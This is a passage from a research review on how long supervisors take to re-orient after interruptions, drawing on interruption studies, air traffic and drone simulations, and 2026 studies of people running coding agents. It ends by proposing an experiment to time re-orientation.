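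Those figures include a lot of switching between windows, so they don't measure re-orientation alone. People switched windows 2 to 2.5 times a minute during the resumption phase, compared with 0.84 times a minute before the alert. Some of that switching was probably to find the right document, and some may have been for unrelated reading. Iqbal and Horvitz suspected that people also spent much of the time remembering what they had been doing, which a log of windows doesn't record.

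The averages also seem to leave out the slowest returns. In 27% of cases, people took more than two hours to get back to the window they had been using just before the alert. Those delays alone would push the average above 32 minutes, so the figures of 11 to 16 minutes must describe a different set of returns.

People returned to suspended work sooner when its windows were more than 75% visible than when they were less than 25% visible, which fits the laboratory evidence on cues. However, a visible window may mainly remind people to return and may not help them understand the work once they do. To regain that understanding, some people pressed "undo" repeatedly to see their last few actions.

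People also interrupted themselves. *Task interruption in software development* (2018) compared 4,910 recorded tasks from 17 professional developers with a survey of 132. Most of those surveyed thought outside interruptions were more disruptive, but the records showed that developers' own decisions to switch did more harm to the task they left. People in the office shadowing study also stayed away longer after interrupting themselves (29 minutes) than after someone else interrupted them (23 minutes), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A supervisor who leaves a review to check on another agent is interrupting their own work. People may tend to leave a task when it is going badly, in which case the switch itself would cause only part of the harm.

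### Which figures apply to a returning supervisor

Most of these measurements are about twenty years old, and working habits have changed since. Mark told KSL NewsRadio that the average time people look at one screen has fallen from two and a half minutes in 2004 to 47 seconds now.

Edit lag is still the closest substitute for re-orientation time, because it is measured from the moment the programmer returns. For an agent that has changed several files, the sessions that began with visits to other code are a better comparison. Their median edit lag of 5 to 15 minutes is a plausible upper limit for an ordinary return. A simple approval takes less time, but re-orienting to code the supervisor has never seen could take more.

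| Figure | Source | What the clock measured | Can it stand in for re-orientation to an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute in 10% of sessions, over 30 minutes in about 30% | Parnin and Rugaber, 85 programmers | First action in the editor after a break, to first edit | Roughly, as an upper bound, because it includes new tasks and debugging |
| No visits to other code in about 7% of sessions | Parnin and Rugaber, 12 developers | Nothing (a count of sessions) | No, but it suggests that people usually look around first |
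| 10 to 15 minutes | Parnin, summary of the extended study | Return to work, to first edit | Roughly, with the same limits as edit lag |
| 120 minutes against 45 | Czerwinski and colleagues, 10 diary keepers | Total length of the task | No |
| 25 min 26 s | Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 24 office workers | Leaving a project, to returning to it | No, it is closer to the time an agent waits |
| 23 min 15 s | Gallup interview, 36 office workers | Leaving a project, to returning to it | No, for the same reason |
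| 8 to 10 minutes | Iqbal and Horvitz, 27 Microsoft employees | Switching to an alert, to reopening any suspended program | No, this is time away |
| 11 to 16 minutes | Iqbal and Horvitz, 27 Microsoft employees | First signs of going back, to more than 15 seconds in the suspended program | Partly, because it includes visits to other windows |
| About 20 minutes against 23 | Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 48 people, mostly students | Answering 12 emails, minus the interruptions | No, it covers the whole task |

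## Catching up on work that moved on during an absence

A supervisor returning to an agent often finds that the code has changed, which rarely happens to a programmer returning to their own code after lunch. Suppose the billing programmer glances at the bug-fix session at 10:05 and sees the agent changing a rounding function that only the invoice page uses. The fix can't affect the export, so the programmer stops worrying about the export. By 10:21 the agent has moved the rounding into a shared file that the export also uses. The programmer may answer the agent's question without considering the export because they remember the 10:05 version so well.

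To catch up, a supervisor has to recall the task, notice that something changed, find the changes that matter and discard beliefs that are no longer true. Most of the evidence on how people do this comes from simulations in which participants watched aircraft on a map or supervised several unmanned vehicles. The participants were away for two minutes at most.

### Static and changing tasks

Psychologists call a task static if it stays the same during an interruption and dynamic if it keeps changing. The video recorder task in Monk and colleagues' experiments was static. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) argue in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* that remedies for static tasks, such as a warning that gives people time to prepare, are less suitable for dynamic ones. People returning to a dynamic task have to infer what they missed from its current state, so the paper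 focuses on help that arrives after the interruption.

If most of the delay comes from taking in a new scene, being able to rehearse while away should matter less. Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, tested this with 60 people directing simulated air traffic. They had to remember to resolve a conflict between two aircraft as soon as a 27-second interruption ended. During the interruption, they either saw a blank screen or did a demanding memory task. Both slowed them down, but the memory task did so no more than the blank screen. In the video-recorder experiment, by contrast, people had resumed faster after a blank screen.

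*Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control* reports the same pattern in two related experiments. Wilson and colleagues' participants were students with limited training, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, found that interruptions reduced situation awareness among 44 new graduates about to enter the profession.

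Memory still helps, though. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, asked 110 people to keep track of certain dots moving among others on a screen. On some trials, an interrupting task hid the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while they kept moving. When the dots then stopped, they all looked the same, and people had to pick out the ones they had been following. People with better working memory (the ability to hold on to information despite distractions) were more accurate after interruptions of every length, although Labonté and Vachon had expected memory to matter less after longer ones. People who were good at visual search resumed faster, but only after the 15- and 30-second interruptions.

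The dots continued along their paths, so someone who remembered where a dot had been could estimate where it had gone. But a supervisor who remembered the 10:05 version of the bug fix could not have worked out from it that the agent would move the rounding into a shared file. The supervisor's memory of the request, such as the condition about old invoices, is still accurate whatever the agent has done to the code.

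*Situation Awareness Recovery* (Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that people returning to a changing scene after an interruption scanned more objects, looked at each one more briefly and took longer to resume. In one experiment, participants watched videos of someone supervising vehicles and then answered questions about the situation. In another, they guided vehicles to targets themselves, and the interruption was a search task in a different panel. After interruptions, people were also more likely to look again at objects they had already seen, which Gartenberg and colleagues think helped revive their goals and plans. A supervisor who reopens the last file they were reading may get the same benefit, even if the code they were checking has moved elsewhere.

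### Lists of changes and instant replays

People are bad at spotting changes they didn't see happen, and they tend not to know it. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes an experiment first published in 2003. Undergraduates monitored either 13 or 40 aircraft on a naval map and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Those whose map showed only the current situation correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability to do the task dropped by 26% after they tried it.

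Other participants had a list beside the map, to which software automatically added every significant change. The list improved their performance, but also circling the changed aircraft in red did not improve it further, probably because the circles cluttered the map and all looked alike. The most useful version let people sort the list and select an entry to highlight that aircraft on the map. With 40 aircraft on the map, this version improved the speed of identifying changes by 80% compared with the map alone.

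St. John and colleagues then compared the linked list with an instant replay, which many people, including interface design specialists, had expected to work well. They recruited 35 members of the public to monitor about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios. Each scenario had about 36 significant changes and five interruptions, three lasting 30 seconds and two lasting two minutes. One group had only the map. Another could press a button to replay, at 20 times normal speed, everything since the start of the last interruption. A third had the same replay with red triangles marking each aircraft as it changed, a fourth had the triangles on the live map without the replay, and the fifth had the list.

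People with the list reported every change, and overall they were 57% faster than people with only the map. For changes that happened during an interruption, they took an average of 10 seconds after returning, compared with 23 seconds for people with only the map and 32 for those with the plain replay. These times run from when people could see the map again until they had reported what had changed, so they include finding each change as well as settling back into the task. According to Smallman and St. John, people with the plain replay found only 60% of the changes, the same as people with no aid. Adding the triangles to the replay raised this to nearly 80%.

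A replay takes time to watch, and people still have to spot the changes in it. At 20 times normal speed, a two-minute absence takes six seconds to replay. But someone who pressed the button three minutes after returning had to watch all five minutes, which took 15 seconds. They were looking for a few significant changes among 50 aircraft, which they had already struggled to spot on the live map. People didn't learn to avoid the replay. They used the plain version about 31 times in the first scenario and 31 times in the last.

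Scrolling through an agent's run log from the top is similar. The supervisor sees events in the order they happened, and the edit that moved the rounding function appears among dozens of routine searches and test runs.

People can notice a change without understanding it. The group with triangles on the live map missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because a triangle showed that an aircraft had changed but not how, and people often guessed. Similarly, a list of the files an agent has edited shows which files changed but not how.

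The list also had the advantage of containing exactly the changes that people had to report, because the researchers had decided in advance what counted as significant, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles of the ship. No summary of an agent's work is guaranteed this advantage. Smallman and St. John deliberately left aside how software should choose which changes to include, but they suggest asking users for rules, such as reporting an aircraft only when it drops below 10,000 feet. It is hard to think of a comparable rule that would catch an agent misunderstanding what a discount is.

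### Timelines for returning supervisors

A timeline is a compromise between a list and a replay. It shows past events as icons, and the supervisor can open the ones that look important. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) tested two versions with nine students, who each supervised four simulated drones. Six times in 35 minutes, the students went to another room and spent about two minutes finding places on an online map. When they returned, they all had a message history. Some had nothing else, some could also click on an icon to see the simulation's map as it had been at that moment, and some could do that and play back a stretch of time at about ten times normal speed.

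The timelines didn't significantly reduce the time people took to recover. People who had a timeline reported more of the events they had missed (90% compared with 75%), but with so few participants this is only a trend. They typically looked through both the icons and the message history before acting, which may have used up any time the icons saved. When the situation was complicated, people tended to recover faster with the icons alone than with the animation, probably because they could jump between events without watching the uneventful periods.

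Some participants found the timeline cluttered. It recorded changes in each drone's status as well as new threats and targets, but participants relied on the threats and targets to decide what to do. They used the status icons mainly to answer the researchers' questionnaire about what had happened. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events relevant to the supervisor's goals.

Supervisors sometimes needed to know what had happened while they were away, even when they could see the current situation. During one absence, a danger area appeared on a drone's route and drifted south. A supervisor who saw only the area's current position could send the drone around either side, but north was the better choice because the area was moving south. The timelines didn't significantly improve people's choices in the complicated cases. A similar problem can arise with code. The bug-fix agent might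 try rounding each line, find that this alters old invoices and undo it. The final code would contain no trace of the attempt, so the supervisor might tell the agent to try it again.

A redesigned timeline did no better at first. In Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, 12 people played a commander protecting a convoy with a team of drones. The timeline made no significant difference to how quickly they recovered or how good their decisions were. Participants with military training took 25 seconds longer on average when they had it, but there were only six of them, and the logs recorded only two people in the whole experiment clicking on the timeline. It was on a separate tablet, and people found it distracting to look back and forth between that and the large wall displays.

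Most participants relied on memory instead. Five compared the map with their mental picture of how it had looked before they left. Six others did the same and also noted the time of the interruption so they could check for messages that had arrived since. Noting the time is a good habit for someone supervising agents because it helps them tell what is new from what they have already seen. Relying on a mental picture is riskier after half an hour than after the one-minute interruptions in this experiment.

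A later test gave a clearer result. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014), commanders of a simulated drone mission recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately when they had a timeline. This timeline was also on a side display, so the aid can help even on a separate screen.

An aid can also hinder people who have several things to do. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, had 62 students judge how threatening aircraft were, estimate when the hostile ones would arrive and fire missiles at them. After a 24-second interruption, students with no aid took 2.15 seconds to make their first click. Those with a table of changes, similar to Smallman and St. John's list, took 2.57 seconds, and those with a display of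 when each aircraft would reach the ship took 2.95. Students with the table also reported a higher mental load than those with no aid.

This was a demanding test for the table because the researchers made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption, so the students had a busier screen but nothing urgent to catch up on. They spent only 4% to 6% of their viewing time on the aids in the first three seconds and 5% to 7% in the first 40. In St. John and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the participants' only task was to report changes. Together, the results suggest showing a supervisor the list of changes when they return to a session and hiding it while they work on another.

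Recovery also took longer than the time to the first click. Across the three groups, the students' eye movements took between 40 seconds and a minute to return to their usual pattern.

### The out-of-the-loop effect

People who leave actions to an automatic system tend to understand the resulting situation less well than people who act for themselves. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop effect, and it may affect even a supervisor who knows about every change the agents made.

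One possible reason comes from the memory-for-goals model, although Altmann and Trafton didn't apply it to this case. A programmer who has decided to round only the total will have thought about that decision several times, so seeing the function again can remind them of the reasons for it. If the agent made the decision, the supervisor has no memory of it and has to work out the reasons from the code or the log, or ask the agent.

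*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) compared four levels of automated help for people supervising four drones. At the highest level, the computer carried out its plans unless the person objected. This level gave the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed more friendly targets. Those mistakes fit the out-of-the-loop effect, since people can't object to an attack if they don't realise the target is friendly. But they may instead have realised too late or trusted the computer too readily, and we can't tell which from the mistakes alone.

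More information didn't always help people keep up. People did worst with a level of help that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. They tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once, when they only needed to deal with the next few events, and the extra work overwhelmed them.

A supervisor can stay involved by making the few decisions on which many others depend. This makes more sense than approving every edit, which would mean never leaving the agent alone for long. If the bug-fix agent asks about rounding before it edits anything, the supervisor will at least remember making that choice when reviewing the three files.

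### From vehicles to code

A diff shows programmers that code has changed, so noticing takes them almost no effort. The aircraft monitors who had only the map had no record of the past, and much of the list's 57% advantage came from supplying one. A summary of an agent's work has to improve on a diff, so there is no reason to expect the same gain.

Finding which changes matter is much harder. One row in a table can fully describe an aircraft's sudden descent, because altitude is a single number, but a design decision may not appear in any one place. If the export agent decides to apply discounts after tax instead of before, that decision might appear as small edits to ten files, including a calculation, a column heading and several tests. Each edit looks reasonable by itself, and the supervisor can recognise the decision only by putting them together. Whether the decision matters may also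 depend on another session, such as the one fixing the discount bug.

A diff doesn't correct the supervisor's outdated beliefs about the code either, because it only compares two versions of the code. A diff against the version they last looked at would help, because it would show that the rounding function is no longer in the file where they remember it. They would still have to realise that the fix can now affect the export.

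The length of an absence may also be a poor guide to how much a supervisor has to catch up on. *Measuring the after effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) tested interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes and suggests that they start to do harm after a shorter time when the task changes faster. Agents change their work at very uneven rates. One that waits half an hour for an answer to a question changes nothing in that time, while another could rewrite ten files in five minutes.

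Returning to an agent is easier in one respect than returning to an aircraft. An aircraft keeps moving while the operator catches up, but an agent that has finished or is waiting for an answer makes no further changes, and the supervisor can usually pause one that is still running. The supervisor still has to learn what changed while they were away, but the work stays the same while they review it.

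Vehicles often can't wait like this. In a simulated rescue mission in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people sent robots into a building to collect objects and lost any robot still inside after eight minutes. They lost more robots as their teams grew from two robots to eight, partly because they sent in more than they could get out in time. With a coding agent, a supervisor who takes an extra minute to understand the rounding question normally loses only a minute of the agent's time. A timeline that helps people notice more without making them faster, like the one in the 2006 drone experiment, could therefore be more useful for coding agents than for drones.

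Some agents do need attention quickly. Somebody will have to find and rewrite every test that the test-writing agent bases on the wrong totals. If an agent could email corrected invoices to customers, a supervisor's late return could allow damage that no change to the code would undo.

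## What has been measured among people running coding agents

Researchers have interviewed people who run coding agents, logged what they do while they wait, and collected records of millions of sessions, mostly in 2026. None of these studies timed how long a supervisor takes to re-orient after leaving an agent. The closest measurement comes from an experiment in which people using an ordinary log took about 100 seconds to answer each question about agent runs they had never seen.

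### Forgotten instructions and missed questions

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in June 2026, all of whom worked in one research organisation and half of whom were PhD interns. They estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several sessions at once and 49% running a single session. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, although one person also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

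After concentrating on one window, one participant would return to another and be unable to remember or find what they had told the agent there to do. The request was presumably still in the session, but the participant had lost track of it among everything the agent had written since. Recalling the request should be the easiest part of returning to a session, because the supervisor wrote it.

Participants also sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, yet people missed these signals more than any others. Ten of the 14 participants kept every session in view, but the windows were sometimes too small to show much detail, and people absorbed in one session still overlooked the others.

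Long and colleagues later surveyed 16 other people before testing a tool on them. Fourteen found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 11 said they missed changes in an agent's status. Eleven spent effort reconstructing what an agent had done, and 15 had difficulty reconstructing its decisions. The out-of-the-loop effect could explain the higher number for decisions, but a difference of four people in such a small survey is weak evidence for it. All but one described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so some of their difficulties may fade with practice.

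The survey shows that these problems are common in one group, but it can't show how much time people lose to them. Someone who loses ten seconds at each switch and someone who loses ten minutes could both call switching taxing.

A person may also have to return to the same task several times. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from a single company. Most rarely watched an agent work, and instead reviewed the result afterwards. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. For example, if the billing programmer tells the bug-fix agent to round only the total, they may have to reread all three files when it finishes, even if the correction needed only one line.

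Unfamiliar code made reviews slower. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code, and said this was much harder because they hadn't written it. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't time any of these reviews.

### Waits of about a minute

Many of the periods people spend away from an agent are very short. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Participants found it hard to plan their waits because an agent might finish in five seconds or take an hour. Ten often watched the agent, although most found its log hard to follow. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media.

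Pu and colleagues then observed 16 other people working with one agent at a time. Half built small web tools and half made short videos. Each person did one task with the agent's normal screen and another with an added side chat called Sidecar, spending about 15 minutes on each. The side chat followed the agent's run, listed decisions the agent had made without instructions, suggested ideas and answered questions. It couldn't change the agent's work, so people were free to think aloud in it.

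The researchers logged 119 waits, with a median length of 76 seconds without the side chat and 72 seconds with it. People spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs without the side chat and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without the side chat and 7 of 63 with it. These figures understate how often attention wandered. The 35% excludes time in programs other than the browser, and a log of tabs would not show that one participant picked up their phone while keeping the agent on screen.

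People felt less scattered with the side chat, but they also had to think harder. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3, while the median for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their own task. They also had to work out what the suggestions meant and how they related to what the agent was doing, and some suggestions were too far ahead to be useful.

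The side chat reduced the need to re-orient mainly by giving people a reason to stay with the agent. This helps less when someone is supervising three agents, because they have to leave two of them whatever the screen shows.

Six participants described interrupting side tasks to check whether the agent had stalled or needed their input. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere." In most interruption experiments, by contrast, the original task is paused, so people can forget about it until the interruption ends. A supervisor who leaves an agent running may switch back several times during the next task to check on it.

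Pu and colleagues reported how long people were away but not how long they took to reorient themselves after returning. Participants also had little at stake in the results, so they may have returned more slowly or checked less carefully than they would have with their own work.

### More window switching, but mixed opinions

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors to examine whether people who use AI tools switch windows more often. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers counted how often each person returned to the editor from another window.

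The monthly number of returns rose by an average of 6.4 each month among the AI users and fell by 7.6 among the others. Over the two years, that adds up to about 150 more returns a month than at the start for the AI users and 175 fewer for the others.

The assistant may not have caused the difference. The AI users' typing also increased much faster, so they may have been spending more time in the editor. People in the comparison group could have used ChatGPT in a browser, since the researchers checked only for the JetBrains assistant. The logs also end in October 2024 and cover a general assistant built into the editor, so they provide little evidence about running several agents at once.

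Sergeyuk and colleagues also surveyed 62 developers who had used AI tools. About 26% thought they switched context more often because of AI, 21% thought they switched less, and 53% noticed no change. These answers may be compatible with the logs, because the survey question was about switching between "different tasks or thought processes", while the log count included every return to the editor, even after looking something up for the same task. One developer said AI had reduced their switching because they no longer had to search Google.

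Both measures count switches but do not time them. If AI users return to the editor more often but only glance at it each time, they could spend less time re-orienting than before.

### From an agent's stop to the next message

Records of agent sessions seem to offer a more direct measure, because they show when an agent stopped and when the person next wrote to it. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. They divided each session into turns. A turn starts with a message from the user and includes everything the agent does until it hands control back.

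The median turn lasted 63 seconds, close to the waits in the side-chat study, and one turn in ten took more than six and a half minutes. Between turns, the stored data that lets the model continue a conversation without reprocessing it sat idle for 2.9 minutes, and the container, the isolated environment in which the agent runs commands, sat idle for 4.1 minutes. The container probably sits idle for longer because the agent may not run any commands while it writes its final reply or begins the next turn. The 2.9 minutes is therefore closer to the time the user took to respond.

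Even so, the gap includes more than re-orientation time. Suppose the bug-fix agent stops with its question at 10:15, as before, and the programmer opens the session at 10:21. They understand the situation by 10:24, spend three minutes trying both kinds of rounding on an old invoice, and send an answer at 10:28. The recorded gap is 13 minutes, of which re-orientation took three. The programmer spent six of the other ten minutes on another session and four working out and typing the answer.

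The gap can also understate the time spent re-orienting. A programmer who reads along while the agent works may re-orient before it stops, then answer within seconds. Some returns leave no gap at all. The median Copilot session had three turns, so it contained two gaps but ended with a third result for the user to review. If the user accepted that result and closed the session, the gaps would not include the final review, which may have been the longest.

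Much of what people do between messages does not appear in the chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for disagreements between developers and agents. The study could identify a disagreement only if the developer wrote about it, so it missed cases where the developer rejected a change or corrected the code by hand without saying so.

With better records, researchers could exclude some of the time that can't be re-orientation. *TraceLab* (2026) released a set of coding-agent records with timestamps and an anonymous identifier for each user. If the same user wrote to the export session at 10:19, they can't have been re-orienting to the bug fix then. Subtracting such periods would give a tighter estimate, but it would still include lunch, phone calls and typing.

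In the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), Anthropic's agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of their prompts. Supervisors therefore seldom return to a question like the one about rounding. More often, the agent says it has finished, and they have to check whether the result is what they wanted, with no question to direct them to the part that matters.

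### How long a turn takes to read

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, cited by Long and colleagues. At that speed, a supervisor would need about ten minutes to read everything the agent wrote in an average turn.

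The agent's output varied with how well the user knew the subject of the task, which Anthropic had a model rate from the conversation:

| User's knowledge of the task | Words per turn | Minutes to read |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 600 | 2.5 |
| All users | 2,400 | 10.1 |
| Expert | 3,200 | 13.4 |

Experts gave instructions that kept the agent working longer, so the people best able to judge its work also had the most to read. The 3,200-word figure applies only to experts, but Long and colleagues quote it as the output of a single user task without saying so.

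The calculation assumes one complete reading at an ordinary pace, so real returns can take more or less time. People skim, and they can often skip routine messages about searches and test runs. But code usually takes longer to read than prose, and a supervisor may have to read a difficult function twice. The average also includes some very long turns, so a typical turn is probably shorter.

The figure is most useful for checking how much a supervisor could have read before replying. A supervisor who replies after two minutes has had time to read about 480 words, a fifth of an average turn. They may have read the parts that mattered, but if the bug-fix agent mentioned in the middle of its output that it had moved the rounding into a shared file, they could easily have missed it.

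The 2.9-minute gap among Copilot users is shorter than the ten minutes, which may mean that people reply without reading most of the output. But Copilot's turns could also be much shorter than Claude Code's. Liu and colleagues give the median output per turn as 1,900 tokens in one place and 265 in another. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 1,900 tokens would take six minutes to read and 265 would take 50 seconds. If the smaller number is right, a typical Copilot user had plenty of time to read everything.

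### Answering questions about an unfamiliar run

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) come closest to timing how long people take to find out what an agent has done. They collected parts of ten real agent sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered all ten questions online. They each answered five using the log that the coding agent OpenCode normally displays and five using a diagram of the agent's steps.

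With the normal log, people took an average of 99.7 seconds per question and answered 76% correctly, compared with 44.0 seconds and 95% with the diagram. People using the log made these errors even though they had nothing else to do and the question told them what to look for.

A supervisor returning to a session could be faster or slower than these participants. The participants hadn't written the original requests, so they had no memory of the goal, whereas a supervisor usually remembers something about the task and may know the code well. But the participants were given a question with a list of possible answers. A supervisor has to decide what to check, perhaps in several places, while trying to keep track of the session they have just left.

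The 100 seconds suggests that finding one fact in an ordinary log can take a minute or two, so a supervisor who needs several facts could plausibly spend five minutes or more. It shouldn't be treated as the average time it takes to return to an agent, because it also includes reading the question and choosing an answer, and each person saw only part of a session.

### How to time re-orientation directly

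Researchers have not yet measured how long people take to make a correct decision about a session after reopening it, or how that time changes with the length of the absence and the number of sessions.

An experiment could measure this with developers who already run several agents. Each participant would learn a small codebase and then give agents a few tasks, each with a condition that matters later, such as leaving old invoices unchanged. The software would show them prerecorded runs, so that everyone returned to the same code and the researchers knew what was wrong with it.

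Participants would supervise one, three or five sessions and be away for 2, 10 or 40 minutes. Those with one session would review unrelated code while away, since an idle break would let them rehearse what they had to do next. In some runs the agent would stop after two minutes and wait, and in others it would keep changing files until the participant returned. If the agent always kept working, a longer absence would also mean more changes to read, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of having more to read.

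Timing would start when the participant opened the session and stop at the first correct decision. Because agents seldom ask questions, on most returns the participant should find supposedly finished work, and would either accept it or send it back with an explanation of the fault. Some of the work should be sound, or people would learn to reject everything. After a wrong decision, the clock would keep running while the participant looked again, and the researchers would count the error separately. Participants who never reached the right decision would stay in the analysis, recorded as having taken longer than the time limit. Dropping them would remove the hardest returns and make re-orientation look quicker than it is.

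The measured time would include making the decision, which takes time even for someone who never left. A comparison group should therefore watch the same run from start to finish and make the same decision. If returning participants needed four minutes and those who had stayed needed a minute and a half, the absence would have added two and a half minutes. A third group could see the session for the first time, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment. If this group took no longer than the returning participants, remembering the request would have saved the returning participants very little time.

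Speed and correct answers wouldn't prove that people understood the work. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers using an agent on unfamiliar code, then asked them to explain how they had worked and how their solution worked. The researchers graded each explanation of the solution against the code the developer had submitted, so a plausible general answer wasn't enough. One developer couldn't explain code that passed most of the tests, while another explained the solution well even though it passed few.

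The experiment could use the same kind of grading on a third of the returns. Half a minute after the participant opened the session, the screen would go blank. They would then have to say what they had asked for, what had changed since they last looked and what would happen if they approved the work. These returns shouldn't count towards the timings, because the questions would prompt people to remember the task.

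Screen recordings could show how people divided their time. Qiao and colleagues distinguished between watching an agent work, reviewing its changes and reading its replies. They warned that time spent looking at code doesn't show why someone was looking at it or whether they understood it, so the recordings would have to supplement the questions.

The results would indicate why resuming a task takes time. If people took longer after 40 minutes away than after ten, even when the agent had been waiting throughout, they had probably forgotten part of the task. If only the amount of changed code made a difference, most of the time would be spent catching up on the changes. If people with five sessions were slower than people with one after the same absence and the same changes, they were probably confusing sessions, as the memory-for-goals model predicts for similar tasks.

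Long absences would make the experiment slow to run. Testing one return after each length of absence would require 52 minutes away in total, so participants supervising a single session would need several visits to provide more than a handful of timings. Long and colleagues tested their tool in 20-minute blocks, which avoided this problem, but they acknowledge that such short blocks may underestimate the cost of recovering context.

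Laboratory participants would also be working on code they had only just learned and wouldn't have to maintain. A follow-up in real workplaces could record when developers open a waiting session and when they next act on it. It could also occasionally ask them, as they open a session, what they expect to find. The researchers wouldn't know the correct decision in advance, but they could compare each answer with what the agent had done.

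## How re-orientation adds to interaction time and limits the number of agents

The longer a supervisor takes to re-orient, the longer each visit to an agent lasts and the fewer agents one person can keep working. Robotics researchers have studied this effect in people steering simulated robots and drones, usually over seconds or a few minutes. No comparable measurements exist for coding agents, so any calculation for them must use assumed times.

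### The parts of a visit

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide interaction time into four parts. In the billing example, they would look like this:

| Part of interaction time | What the programmer does |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and selection | Sees that two sessions have stopped and decides to open the bug fix |
| Context switching | Recalls the condition about old invoices and finds out what the agent has changed |
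| Problem solving | Works out which kind of rounding leaves old invoices alone |
| Command expression | Types the answer |

Context switching in this sense is the same as re-orientation. Olsen and Goodrich had called it context acquisition a year earlier.

Software can take over some of the selection. Olsen and Goodrich consider a system that shows the operator each robot in turn, which takes no thought but may leave the robot in most trouble until last. They also consider a system that picks the robot that seems to need the most help. They compare this to a security system that shows a guard the camera detecting the most movement, which during a windstorm would keep showing waving trees.

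A tool that automatically opened the next waiting session would save the supervisor from choosing one. But Olsen and Goodrich point out that the supervisor still has to understand the situation, and may take longer to do so without knowing why the software chose that session.

### Switching between robots

Olsen and Wood couldn't time the four parts separately because most of the work happens in the operator's head, so they calculated a combined figure called interaction effort. They measured how long a robot kept making progress after a command, then divided that time by the average number of robots in motion when people had more robots than they could use.

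In the main tests, groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each using up to 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The robots differed in how well they got around obstacles, but people controlled them all the same way. People kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, and 5.1 of the most capable. Interaction effort was about the same for both (3.06 and 2.88), as the fan-out formula predicts when only the robots' abilities change.

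A slow robot takes longer to run into something, so people can leave it alone for longer. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot to a fifth of its top speed, the number of robots people kept moving rose from 1.6 to 4.4, and interaction effort rose by 39%. They think people with more robots in motion spent more time monitoring them and switching context. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because anything that left robots idle, such as a shortage of useful places to send them, would also raise the calculated effort.

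Display size also affected interaction effort, which rose by 25% to 46% on a smaller screen where people had to scroll to see the whole maze. A supervisor who has to scroll through a narrow terminal window to find an agent's question has a similar problem.

In a simulated game of capture the flag, people supervising four or eight robots acted faster when they repeated an action than when they changed to a different one. The extra time needed to change actions was the same with eight robots as with four, but it was longer when the robots were more autonomous. The out-of-the-loop effect may explain why autonomy added time, since people who have left more to the robots have more to work out when they step in.

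A robot's performance can also keep getting worse while its operator catches up. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), 40 students steered simulated robots through mazes. They had to leave each robot for 5 to 60 seconds while they steered another or did arithmetic. After they came back, the robot's performance took some time to start improving. Crandall and colleagues used this delay to estimate the switching cost, though they warned that the estimate may not always be accurate.

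To keep a robot's performance above an acceptable level, an operator therefore has to return before it falls to that level. With a coding agent, the supervisor can usually avoid this by pausing the agent first.

### Three kinds of waiting

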